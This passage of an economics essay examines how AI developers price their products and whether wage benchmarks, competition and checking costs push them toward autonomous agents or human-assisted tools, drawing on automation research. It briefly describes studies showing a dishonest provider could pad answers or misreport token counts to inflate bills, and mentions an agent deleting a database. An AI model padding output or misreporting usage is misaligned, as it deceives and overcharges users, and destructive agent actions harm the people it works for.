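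Charging for outcomes only works if buyer and seller can agree on what counts as a result. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined the price pages of the 50 companies on Forbes's list of leading AI firms in September 2026. He counted 52 product lines, of which 29 had public pricing. Sixteen of the 29 used a flat subscription with a usage limit, and one, Sierra, charged for outcomes. Three more companies charged for outcomes in a separate group he chose for its unusual pricing, and all three sold customer service. Both parties can inspect the record of a resolved support request, but the quality of a legal memo is harder to verify.

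These findings limit how far Bek's argument applies today. He lists accounting, tax and insurance among the best markets for finished work, yet Gupta found no outcome pricing outside customer service. Gupta's sample could easily have missed some, since 23 of the 52 product lines had no public prices and startups that sell professional services often quote prices privately. Established software companies mostly responded to AI by adding usage charges to their per-seat fees.

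### Tokens reward long runs as well

A developer that bills by the token also earns more from autonomy, even if it never compares its prices to wages. An assistant produces text at roughly the rate a person can read it, while an agent that runs for hours doesn't have that limit. If a person has to approve each step, the developer can't bill for the time the agent spends waiting, so human attention limits how much a customer can spend.

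Morningstar's interview about Anthropic contains some evidence of this. The analyst, Harrison Rolfes, reports that customers are running more agents to complete more steps, and he cites July figures from Vercel, a software company that gives developers access to AI models. The average price per token fell 13.6%, but Vercel's customers used 59% more tokens, so total spending rose 37%. Those figures cover every kind of use, so they don't prove that autonomous work caused the growth.

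Token billing can also reward waste. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) demonstrates five ways a dishonest provider could lengthen its answers, all of which raised the bill substantially but left the answers about as useful. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider could also misreport how it divided an answer into tokens, and proposes charging by the character instead. Neither paper's experiments are evidence that a real provider does this, but they illustrate how token billing rewards longer runs whether or not the extra length helps. A vendor selling finished work would count that extra length as a cost.

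Developers that bill by the token and those that bill by the resolved ticket both have reasons to build autonomous agents, which makes it harder to blame wage benchmarks for them. If a developer that sells tokens shifts toward autonomy, its per-token pricing explains the change at least as well as the $30 trillion figure in its sales pitch.

### What competition does to the price

A customer won't pay more for an agent than for a person who does the same work, so the wage limits the price, but competition can push the price well below that limit. In the earlier example of a $10 task with errors at $50, a vendor with no rivals and a computing cost of $1 could charge up to $8 for its unsupervised agent and keep $7. If a rival offered an equally good agent that cost $1.50 to run, the first vendor could charge no more than about $1.50, which would leave it 50 cents. If the wage then rose to $40,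 the vendor could still charge only about $1.50, whereas without the rival it could charge up to $38.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) designs an auction for AI work that follows this logic. Providers bid what a query costs them to serve. The cheapest qualified provider wins, and its nearest competitor's bid determines the price. Users may pay less than under today's fixed prices when providers have similar costs, but they may pay more when one provider is much cheaper to run than the next, because that provider can keep most of its cost advantage.

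The market for AI models looks a lot like the competitive case. Woolf (2026) lists the year's price cuts in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, then cut both prices by 80% five weeks later, although wages had not fallen by a similar amount. Without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on quality for the money. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September.

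Stevens's figure of three cents on the dollar also puts the price far below the wage. Among firms that had relied somewhat less on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents, although that estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter. He thinks the true figure is between the two. Even 30 cents would leave the customer with most of the saving, but if the figure is near 30 cents, some vendors could be pricing as Sierra does.

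Some investors expect vendors to do much better. Tomasz Tunguz argues that for now they face no price competition on each agent and "can price at par to a person". Monetizely's *Agentic Pricing* replies that he has confused an arbitrage with a lasting competitive advantage. A vendor can profit from the gap between the cost of computing and the cost of a person, but the gap itself doesn't stop a second vendor from doing the same. The reply is more convincing, at least for work that several vendors can do equally well.

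Vendors can hold a price nearer the wage when customers have no comparable alternative. One agent may be much more reliable than the others, or one vendor may have costs its rivals can't match. The best models have partly escaped the general fall in prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with competition driving the decline since May 2024, but that flagship model prices showed no steady downward trend. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's effective token price had fallen 22% since the start of August but was still nearly double OpenAI's.

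Switching costs help vendors as well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studies a marketplace where developers can change models easily, and notes that large companies probably switch more slowly because they have already tested and approved a model inside their own systems. An agent that has learned a company's billing rules would be even harder to replace. A vendor might win the contract with a price close to computing cost and later raise the price toward the wage.

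Even then, the wage comparison may not last. Activant acknowledges that it breaks down once agents do things no person could, such as 400 fraud checks in 50 milliseconds, or once customers are too lean to have a team to compare against. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 a resolved support request could cost more than $3 in computing and other expenses, which is more than many offshore workers cost. In that market the ceiling would be lower than the vendor's costs, so the vendor would have no wage saving to sell.

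However, competition between vendors does not remove the pull toward autonomy, because the customer who receives the savings still has to choose a product. When errors cost $50, an unsupervised agent at the competitive price of $1.50 leaves the customer $6.50 better off per task, while an assistant would leave the customer only $3 better off even if it were free. When errors cost $200, the free assistant is better than the unsupervised agent, which leaves the customer only 50 cents better off, but a reviewed agent at $1.50 is better than both, with a gain of $4.50. A developer that ignored wages and sold only an assistant would still lose customers with $50 errors to a rival selling an unsupervised agent, and customers with $200 errors to a rival whose agent works with a reviewer.

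## What does the economics of automation predict and find?

Companies automate more when wages are high and workers are scarce, and economists have good evidence of this from farms and factories. The makers of harvesters and industrial robots sold their machines without charging for each job replaced, so wages can influence what technology gets developed even when its price isn't based on them. In theory, a company gains from replacing a worker whenever the machine costs less than the wage, even if the economy as a whole gains little or loses. Economists disagree about whether this has pushed AI developers too far toward automation, and neither side has much data yet.

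### Tasks, machines and new work

Most of this research uses the *task model*, which Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed from earlier work. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) starts from the idea that making anything means completing a set of tasks. Producing a car, for instance, requires designing it, buying the parts, assembling them and welding them. For some tasks, a machine can fully replace a worker. If the worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* tasks an hour, each task costs *w*/*a*, and the company automates it if a machine can do it for less.

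Automation affects workers in two ways. Through the displacement effect, the people who did the task lose it and compete for other work. Through the productivity effect, the product becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Wages can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, but either way workers receive a smaller share of the adopting company's income. A tool that only speeds up a worker at her existing task doesn't count as automation in this model, even if it leads to layoffs.

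Companies that automate often grow and hire more than their competitors do. Restrepo warns that this is weak evidence about total employment, since an adopter can expand while employers overall need fewer workers. An AI vendor's story about a customer that bought agents and kept hiring is weak evidence for the same reason.

The model also explains why two centuries of automation haven't left people without work. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a race between automation and new tasks. Farm machinery reduced agricultural employment from the late nineteenth century, but manufacturing and services created clerical jobs and specialised trades over the same period. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

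But new work doesn't always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mainly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which usually require more education. Workers' share of the value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, a decline that Acemoglu and colleagues associate with automation.

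### When the machine is barely cheaper

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term *so-so automation* for machines that are just good enough to adopt. In the notation above, the cost per task of such a machine is only slightly below *w*/*a*. Such a machine displaces as many people as a much better one would, but saves so little money that it creates hardly any demand for other work.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm processes 1,000 invoices a day, pays $10 in wages for each, and charges its customers the same amount. It then starts using software to process 600 of the invoices.

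| | Software costs $9.50 per invoice | Software costs $2 per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices no longer processed by people | 600 | 600 |
| Average cost, and price, per invoice | $9.70 | $5.20 |
| Saving per day at the original volume | $300 | $4,800 |
| Rise in demand, per 1% price cut, needed to restore the lost work | About 30% | About 1.4% |

Because people still process 40% of the invoices, total volume would have to reach 2,500 a day before they had 1,000 to process again. The $2 software lowers the price by 48%, and customers who are fairly sensitive to price might buy enough to reach that volume. The price falls by only 3% with the $9.50 software, and no realistic customer would buy that much more in response.

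Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus as examples of so-so automation. It reports that Acemoglu fears a future full of such automation more than one in which AI takes every job. He and Restrepo argued in 2019 that AI was likely to be so-so because it was moving into work that people already do well, such as recognising images and speech. Falling token prices have since made that outcome less likely.

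A cheap agent can still be so-so if its errors are expensive. In the earlier $10 example, when each mistake cost $200, the unsupervised agent replaced all the human work but left the customer barely better off.

A vendor's price can have a similar effect on customers. If excellent software costs $1 per invoice to run but the vendor charges $9.50, the bookkeeping firm is still in the position shown in the left-hand column of the table. The vendor keeps most of the saving as profit, and the price of bookkeeping barely falls. The displaced bookkeepers then depend on whatever work the vendor's spending creates elsewhere. This problem is worst when a vendor charges close to the full wage. At Sierra's price, customers keep most of the saving.

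### A wage can overstate the cost of a worker

The simplest task model assumes that a wage measures what a worker's time is worth to the economy. Wages often exceed that value because some people earn more than they could elsewhere with the same skills, and the difference is called a labour rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or employers paying above the market rate to keep staff motivated. Extra pay for a rare skill or a dangerous job is not a labour rent.

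When a job pays a rent, meaning more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere, the employer may gain from automating work that the economy would be better off leaving to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that American automation displaced workers from jobs with rents of about 35%. At that premium, a worker who earns $10 per task could produce about $7.40 in the same time in another job. If a machine does the task for $9, the employer saves $1, but the economy loses $1.60 because it spends $9 to free up labour worth $7.40. The economy loses whenever the machine's cost falls between the worker's value elsewhere and the wage. If the machine costs less than $7.40, the economy gains too, although the worker still loses the rent.

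Taxes can widen that range. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) complained in Project Syndicate that governments tax labour while giving companies tax breaks on investment.

Among tasks that machines could do equally well, the ones with the highest rents offer employers the largest savings. To test whether companies target these tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo used American data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex and ethnicity, and tracked automation across 49 industries, as Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, explains. They looked for two signs of targeting:

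- If automation removes jobs with rents, the best-paid members of an exposed group should lose more than its lowest-paid members, who have no rent to lose. The largest losses fell between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. Workers at the very top lost less, which the theory allows if machines can't yet do some of the best-paid tasks.
- Workers exposed to automation should move out of jobs that pay unusually well for their skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified such jobs by pay differences between industries and occupations, by how much people lost after layoffs, and by how rarely workers quit. Exposed groups had moved away from these jobs more than others had.

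They attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. They estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that replacing workers with high rents cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain. Acemoglu told Dizikes that it is possible to reduce costs while reducing productivity.

The wage pattern is stronger evidence than the productivity figure, because the productivity figure assumes that rents stay fixed while companies automate. If employers and workers could renegotiate pay efficiently, companies would have less reason to automate these jobs, and the loss would be smaller.

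Rents matter for wage-benchmarked pricing because a vendor that sizes its market by payroll counts them as revenue it could win. Some of the professions that Bek recommends to founders, such as accounting, have licensing rules, so their wages may well include rents. For much office work, however, an AI agent's computing cost is so low that automating the task would make sense even if workers were paid only what their work is worth elsewhere. Rents are more likely to change the decision to automate when mistakes, human review or installation bring the agent's full cost close to the wage.

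### Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks companies aim at wages partly because of how computer scientists have defined success. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that this goal encourages researchers to copy human abilities instead of extending them.

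Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of his time, such as herding sheep, making pottery and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had far more leisure, but still no vaccines, aeroplanes or telephones. Most economic progress since then has come from new goods and abilities, so Brynjolfsson concludes that augmentation can create much more value than automation. In the bookkeeping example, people earned $6,000 a day for processing the 600 invoices, so software that took over only those invoices could save at most $6,000 a day. The value of an entirely new service is not limited by existing wages in this way.

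The trap is that people lose their bargaining power when a technology replaces them. They can no longer insist on a share of what it earns, so wealth and influence pass to whoever owns the machines, and those who lose out may then be too weak politically to change direction. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and policymakers all have more incentive to automate than society's interests justify, though he doesn't oppose automation itself.

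His argument about value is more convincing for a whole economy than for one company. A vendor can see payroll in its customers' accounts but has to guess at the demand for something new, and competitors may copy a new product before its inventor profits. The cap is also less strict than it sounds. If invoices cost $5.20 instead of $10, customers may buy many more of them, and what people used to earn doesn't limit the value of that extra work. Autonomous agents can also take on work that nobody did before, such as negotiating Bek's neglected supplier contracts.

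### Do expensive workers lead to new machines?

Wages can influence what developers build only if inventors respond to the cost of labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of rents doesn't test this, because it takes inventions as given and examines which ones companies adopt. Other economists have studied inventors directly.

Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella searched machinery patents for words associated with automation. Machine makers care about wages in each country where they sell, so the researchers used each company's past patents to estimate how much each country's market mattered to it. Two German machine makers could then face different wage changes if one sold mostly in Spain and the other mostly in the United States. When the wages of low-skilled workers in its markets rose by 10%, a company filed at least 20% more automation patents. Other machinery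 patents did not respond in the same way, so wages seem to have affected the kind of machine that companies invented. Companies with more exposure to Germany also invented relatively less automation after the Hartz reforms of the early 2000s, which made German labour cheaper and more plentiful.

A scarcity of workers has a similar effect. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries whose populations were ageing at different speeds. Ageing leaves fewer of the middle-aged workers who do much of the manual work in factories. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in the adoption of industrial robots. Faster-ageing countries also patented more automation technology. Migrants move to where the jobs are, so a country's age structure might reflect its economy. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo also used birth rates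 from decades earlier to predict ageing, and the relationship held.

The clearest case is a sudden loss of workers. At the end of 1964, the United States closed the bracero programme, excluding almost half a million seasonal farm workers from Mexico. Politicians expected this to raise American farm workers' wages. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none, and found no detectable effect on farm wages or employment. Growers had adopted machines where they could, and otherwise changed their crops. In California, machines picked only a few percent of the tomatoes grown for processing in 1964, and nearly all of them by the end of the decade.

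Higher wages encourage automation more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) model tasks of different complexity and find that companies may automate tasks of intermediate complexity while leaving the simplest ones to people. This happens when low-skilled workers are cheap and machines for the simplest tasks are expensive. Minimum wages make this pattern less likely.

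### From tomato harvesters to AI agents

The machinery evidence supports part of the argument about AI, because if wages can affect the machines engineers invent, they can probably affect the software they write. But the effect in these studies didn't depend on pricing machines against wages. A farmer who bought a tomato harvester paid for a machine, and the cost of pickers mattered because it determined how much the machine would save. An AI developer that charges by the token has the same reason to notice where labour is expensive. These studies are therefore better evidence that high wages encourage autonomy than that pricing AI against wages does.

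AI also threatens different workers than this machinery does. Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors found that higher wages for *skilled* workers tended to reduce automation patents, presumably because companies need engineers and technicians to run the machines. AI agents can do some of that skilled work, so higher pay for programmers could increase demand for coding agents, the opposite of the effect in machinery, but the patent study can't show whether it does.

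A harvester's designers decide years in advance that it will replace pickers, and it can't later be switched into an assistant, while an AI developer can sell one model both as a chat assistant and inside an autonomous agent. Acemoglu and Restrepo made a related point in 2019 when they called AI a "technology platform" with many possible uses, unlike industrial robots, which companies mostly use to automate narrow tasks. Wages may therefore influence AI products faster than they influenced machinery, because developers can respond by changing settings and sales strategy as well as research. Developers can also reverse a choice between assistance and autonomy more easily, unless they have spent heavily on training for one kind of use.

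The cases also differ in timing. The tomato harvester already existed when the braceros left, so growers could respond quickly. A highly paid profession won't get a reliable AI agent just because customers would pay for one. The patent evidence suggests that high wages increase the effort to build it, but we can learn little from that evidence about how soon the effort succeeds.

### Are developers building the wrong kind of AI?

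Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that AI companies invest too little in what they call pro-worker AI, which makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. An "Automator" gives instructions that an untrained person can follow, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. An "Assistant" helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, and "Liftoff" teaches them to maintain spacecraft. Only Liftoff is clearly good for workers in their scheme, because it creates new work that few people yet do. The Assistant might hurt experienced mechanics by allowing novices to compete with them.

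This distinction differs from the one between assistants and autonomous agents, because all three tools work alongside a person. Even the tool that lowers mechanics' pay the most needs someone to do the manual work.

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies might prefer the Automator:

- Managers may want to weaken a union or capture workers' rents for shareholders, even if total productivity suffers.
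- Developers build what those managers will buy. If developers believe customers care mainly about cutting costs, better tools for workers may be slow to appear.
- The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and may see other products as a threat to it. Startups that depend on these companies as platforms and customers face the same pressure.
- Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence, a machine that exceeds all human abilities, as their highest goal. A company that expects to build one soon has little reason to invest in tools for workers it will replace.

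Two of these reasons could apply however a company charges. A researcher who wants to build a general intelligence may try to do so whether her employer sells seats, tokens or finished work, and a company can be good at making automation software regardless of how it bills for it. So even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right about the direction of AI, pricing may account for only part of it.

No authoritative estimates exist of how developers divide their investment, and Acemoglu and colleagues call their view that companies aren't adopting pro-worker AI an "informal assessment". They acknowledge that pro-worker tools might simply be less profitable or harder to build, though they doubt this is the whole explanation. In 2019, MIT Sloan quoted Acemoglu and Restrepo conceding that they lacked "definitive evidence" of resources going to the wrong kind of AI. BCG's survey of software buyers also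 raises doubts about whether customers are demanding full automation.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the paper's definition of pro-worker technology contradicts itself. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to lower the pay for it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore have mixed feelings about tools that let less-trained workers do expert tasks. Gans replies that education also makes capabilities less scarce. When only a few people could read and write, they benefited from that scarcity, but nobody now considers universal schooling bad for workers.

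Gans also objects that he can't connect the paper's recommendations to a market failure. Economists favour action on fossil fuels because they can identify a harm, pollution, that the price leaves out. He wants a similar account of what the AI market fails to price.

Gans is right that the definition is hard to apply, since Acemoglu and colleagues are themselves unsure whether several of their real-world examples will help workers. Gans is less fair about the market failure, because labour rents are a specific reason for private and social gains to diverge, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have measured them. But that evidence covers companies that bought machinery and software between 1980 and 2016, so it doesn't show that AI developers today neglect products that would make more money or do more good.

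Automation can also widen opportunity for workers who lack the skill it replaces. Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue this in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that expertise, so many more people could drive for a living. On this view, who gains depends on whose tasks a machine takes over, and automating a scarce skill can reduce inequality. Someone who asks only whether a product automates or augments could miss this effect, because the same software replaces one worker's knowledge and extends another's.

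Acemoglu and colleagues report figures that fit both sides. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes. Established drivers lost out, but newcomers gained work that many of them presumably preferred to their alternatives, and passengers got more rides. Driverless taxis may be harder to defend on these grounds, since they don't create openings for new drivers.

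### The AI Layoff Trap

Companies might also automate too much because each one ignores what its layoffs do to other companies' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A worker who loses her job spends less, and some of the lost spending would have gone to her employer's competitors. The employer keeps all the savings from replacing her but bears only part of the lost sales.

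The model has *N* identical companies. Replacing a worker saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes *ℓ* of spending from the industry, which depends on three things: the wage, the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and the share of lost income that they don't recover through new jobs or benefits. The companies split the industry's sales equally, so each one loses only *ℓ*/*N* of revenue when it replaces a worker. Automation also gets harder as a company does more of it, at a rate *k*. The fraction of jobs that each company automates is then

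(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*,

while the fraction that would maximise the companies' combined profit is

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

If the wage is $10 and AI costs $3, *s* is $7. If displaced workers recover 30% of their income and would have spent half of the rest within the industry, *ℓ* is $3.50. With seven companies, each bears only 50 cents of that. With the value of *k* from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, each company automates 65% of its jobs, although all of them would earn the most if they all stopped at 35%. Automation adds about 61 cents of profit per job at 35% and 16 cents at 65%. Workers are also worse off at 65%, because more of them have lost their jobs.

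Foreseeing the damage doesn't stop companies from laying off workers, because a company that kept its workers would still lose sales from its competitors' layoffs and would give up its own savings. More competitors make the problem worse, since each company bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that wage cuts and new competitors don't remove the distortion. They also conclude that more productive AI increases it, because each company hopes to take sales from the others, but none succeeds.

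The result depends on strong assumptions. Workers in the example spend half their income on their own industry's products. That might be reasonable if the whole economy is treated as one industry, but few bookkeepers spend much on bookkeeping. If the share is 2%, companies automate 69.8% of jobs when 68.6% would be best for them, a difference too small to matter. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the harm, because layoffs also reduce spending in every other industry. That is plausible, but a model of the whole economy would also have to include spending by AI companies, their staff and their suppliers.

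In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the industry and displaced workers recover only part of their pay. Relaxing either assumption reduces the distortion. It disappears if displaced workers find jobs that pay as well as their old ones. If the new jobs pay better, companies automate too little. A monopoly also has no distortion, because it bears the whole loss of sales.

The model also measures losses in money. In the basic version, the industry produces the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so when workers spend less, prices fall until everything sells. Anyone whose income hasn't changed can then buy more, but the calculation omits that benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this omission for the version in which AI raises output. They also say that too few workers have been displaced for the effect to be detectable, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability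 rather than the current state of the economy.

Their model complicates the claim that wage-benchmarked pricing promotes autonomy, because the customer's cost of AI is whatever the vendor charges. If the vendor in the example charged $9.50 for each $10 job, the customer would save 50 cents per job, the same amount it would lose in sales, so it would automate nothing. At Sierra's rate of a quarter of the wage, it would automate 70% of its jobs. A price close to the wage therefore gives developers more reason to build autonomous agents but customers less reason to use them. Competition that drives the price down has the opposite effects.

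## When does keeping a human in the work pay better?

Keeping a person in the work pays better when the person costs less than making an AI reliable enough to work alone. This is most likely when the AI can do only scattered parts of a job, when few customers share the cost of improving it, or when checking its results is expensive. These conditions don't always favour an assistant, because the cheapest arrangement is often an agent that does most of the work and leaves the hard cases, or a final check, to a person.

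### The last points of accuracy cost the most

An AI gets more expensive to improve as it approaches the accuracy of the people it would replace. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a study from MIT and IBM, model a firm that decides how accurate to make its AI and pays people to finish what the AI can't. In radiology, for example, the AI might narrow a scan down to three plausible diagnoses and leave the radiologist to choose. For the part of a task that AI could in principle do, the firm's cost is

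*W* × (1 − *r*) + *K*,

where *W* is the cost of having people do all of it, *r* is the share of their time that the AI saves, and *K* is the cost of building and running the AI. Greater accuracy raises both *r* and *K*, but *K* rises faster and faster. The firm should stop improving the AI when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves. If that point comes before the AI matches people's usual accuracy, the firm automates only partly.

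To estimate these costs, Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models under 80 combinations of data, model size, training length and number of categories. They calculated *r* from how much uncertainty a model removes, because psychologists have found that people decide more slowly when more options remain. The table gives their estimates for two systems.

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
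|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Model size, in parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Labour saved when sorting images into 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Labour saved when sorting images into 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

Training the larger system takes about 100 times as much computation, because the model is 20 times the size and trains for five times as many steps. On the simple task, it does less than 11 percentage points more of the work. Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to sort images into two categories, and training the smaller system costs $500. At the same price per unit of computation, the larger one would cost $50,000 to train and save an extra $10,700 a year in wages, so the firm would need more than four years to recover the difference. It might reasonably keep the smaller system and pay someone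 to do the remaining fifth of the work.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in American jobs, using a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work. If each firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for visual work that AI could do. Partial automation would account for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4.

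They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, and not just a stage on the way to full automation. But sharing a system between firms changes this result. If 1,000 firms like the one above used the larger system, they would save an extra $10.7 million a year between them, and the training would still cost $50,000. With one system per task for the whole American economy, Li and colleagues find that full automation is cheapest for 95.8% of the pay. An AI vendor is closer to this situation because it can sell the same model to every customer. Their estimates therefore support partial automation mainly for firms that build their own AI and for vendors with few customers.

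Complicated tasks are a partial exception. When the firms in an industry share systems, AI could take over about 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species. Each of these tasks has more than 250 possible answers, so AI could take over only 6% of zoologists' time, all of it through partial automation.

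The study covers only image recognition and uses much smaller models than today's agents do. It also treats the error rate of current employees as good enough, so it leaves out the cost of the errors that remain. A customer who loses $200 on each error might want a person to check the work even when the task is fully automated.

Developers can also sell partial automation as an agent rather than an assistant. Li and colleagues cite work by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, who found that the best way to divide decisions between people and AI was to send people only the cases the AI was unsure about, as in the earlier example of flagged tasks. Under that policy, showing people the AI's predictions helped little, because they gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed confident. This favours an agent that escalates hard cases over an assistant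 that advises on all of them.

### One check for a chain of steps

Li and colleagues treat tasks separately, but most work is a sequence of tasks, and an AI can pass its output from one step to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, she can check just the draft report instead of the output of each step. The paper calls those three steps a *chain*.

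A longer chain needs fewer human checks but has a higher risk of failure. If checking an attempt takes *t* minutes and the AI completes each step correctly with probability *q*, a chain of *n* steps needs an average of *t*/*qⁿ* minutes of human time, including repeated attempts. The table applies this formula to a ten-step job in which each step would take a person five minutes by hand and each check takes one minute.

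| Chance that the AI gets a step right | Human minutes, checking every step | Human minutes, checking only the end | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.3 | 35.4 | Four chains, 9.9 minutes |
| 80% | 12.5 | 9.3 | Two chains, 6.1 minutes |
| 90% | 11.1 | 2.9 | One chain, 2.9 minutes |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.1 | One chain, 1.1 minutes |

As the AI improves, the firm merges steps into longer blocks and drops the checks between them. Once the success rate reaches about 87% per step, a single check at the end costs least. Review becomes affordable because one minute of attention now covers ten steps. Chaining therefore favours keeping a human at the end of a process and removing people from the middle.

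Adding a step to an AI chain can save time even when a person does that step better. Suppose the AI never fails at the first and third of three steps but gets the middle one right 90% of the time, and a person can do the middle one by hand in half a minute. If the person does it, they also have to check the AI's work before and after it, and the whole job takes 2.5 minutes. Leaving all three steps to the AI takes 1.1 minutes.

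A firm can switch abruptly from using AI on one step to using it on two. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a short step needs a highly skilled worker and is hard for AI, while a longer step needs less skill and is easy for AI. As AI improves, the firm first uses it only on the longer step, and costs fall gradually from 18 units to about 12.5. Once AI passes a certain quality, the firm uses it for both steps and keeps only the less skilled worker, and costs fall steeply toward 2. A vendor could sell an assistant for the longer step for years and then lose the market after a small improvement in AI.

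When this firm switches, the AI completes both steps correctly on only about 16% of attempts. The switch still saves money because another attempt takes a few minutes of a low-paid worker's time. But that worker has to recognise every failure, including those in a step she lacks the skill to do. In the user studies of agent oversight, people missed small errors with large effects, so the model probably makes dropping the expert look safer than it is.

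An AI can take on a chain of steps only if the steps that suit it sit next to each other. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's background research, slides and examples form one block of preparation that an AI can do before anyone checks it. A tutor does similar things in between diagnosing a student's mistakes and responding to them, so there is no long stretch to hand over. They also used a language model to order the tasks in American occupations into typical workflows, and compared these with data on how people use Claude. AI did fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps were scattered than in occupations with the same number side by side. The workflows are a model's guesses, but the result suggests that assistants suit jobs like tutoring, where a person has to step in constantly.

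### Who gains from an assistant?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares an economy with autonomous AI, which can work alone, to one with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. In its model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and take problems they can't solve to experts. Autonomous AI can fill either role.

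Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because computers that would otherwise sit idle can work independently. The most knowledgeable people gain most from it. If agents can solve 85% of problems and ask for help with the rest, and each request takes half the time an expert would spend on one job, an expert can supervise about 13 agents. The least knowledgeable people do better with AI that only advises, because it helps them without competing for their work.

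Much of the difference comes from the price of computing. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can use. If AI can only advise, some of that computing power goes unused, and competition drives the price of AI advice to zero. A novice who can solve nothing alone then keeps all 0.85 units of output she produces on average with the AI's help. If AI can also work alone, nobody will rent it out for less than the 0.85 it could produce by itself. The novice needs half of an AI agent's time, which costs 0.425, and she keeps the other 0.425.

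For a company selling AI, this is a strong argument against assistants. The same system earns 0.85 per agent if it can work alone and nothing if it can't. But real computing power isn't that plentiful, and a vendor with better AI than its rivals could charge for advice. The economic model also treats an unsolved problem as lost output, but an agent that deletes a database does more harm than one that fails to finish. Including such losses would reduce the advantage of autonomy.

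Evidence on earlier AI tools fits the prediction that assistants help novices most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) cites a study of customer support in which an assistant raised productivity by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices. Novices also earn less, so a vendor that prices its assistant as a share of the user's wage would charge them the least, even though they benefit the most.

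### Do people improve on what the AI does alone?

A vendor choosing between an assistant and an autonomous agent needs to compare a person using AI with the AI working alone. This is a harder test for the assistant than comparing people with and without it, which nearly always makes the assistant look good.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) makes both comparisons. The three researchers used AI agents to find and combine published experiments on generative AI. This updated their 2024 meta-analysis, in which most of the experiments involved older kinds of AI. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

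| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
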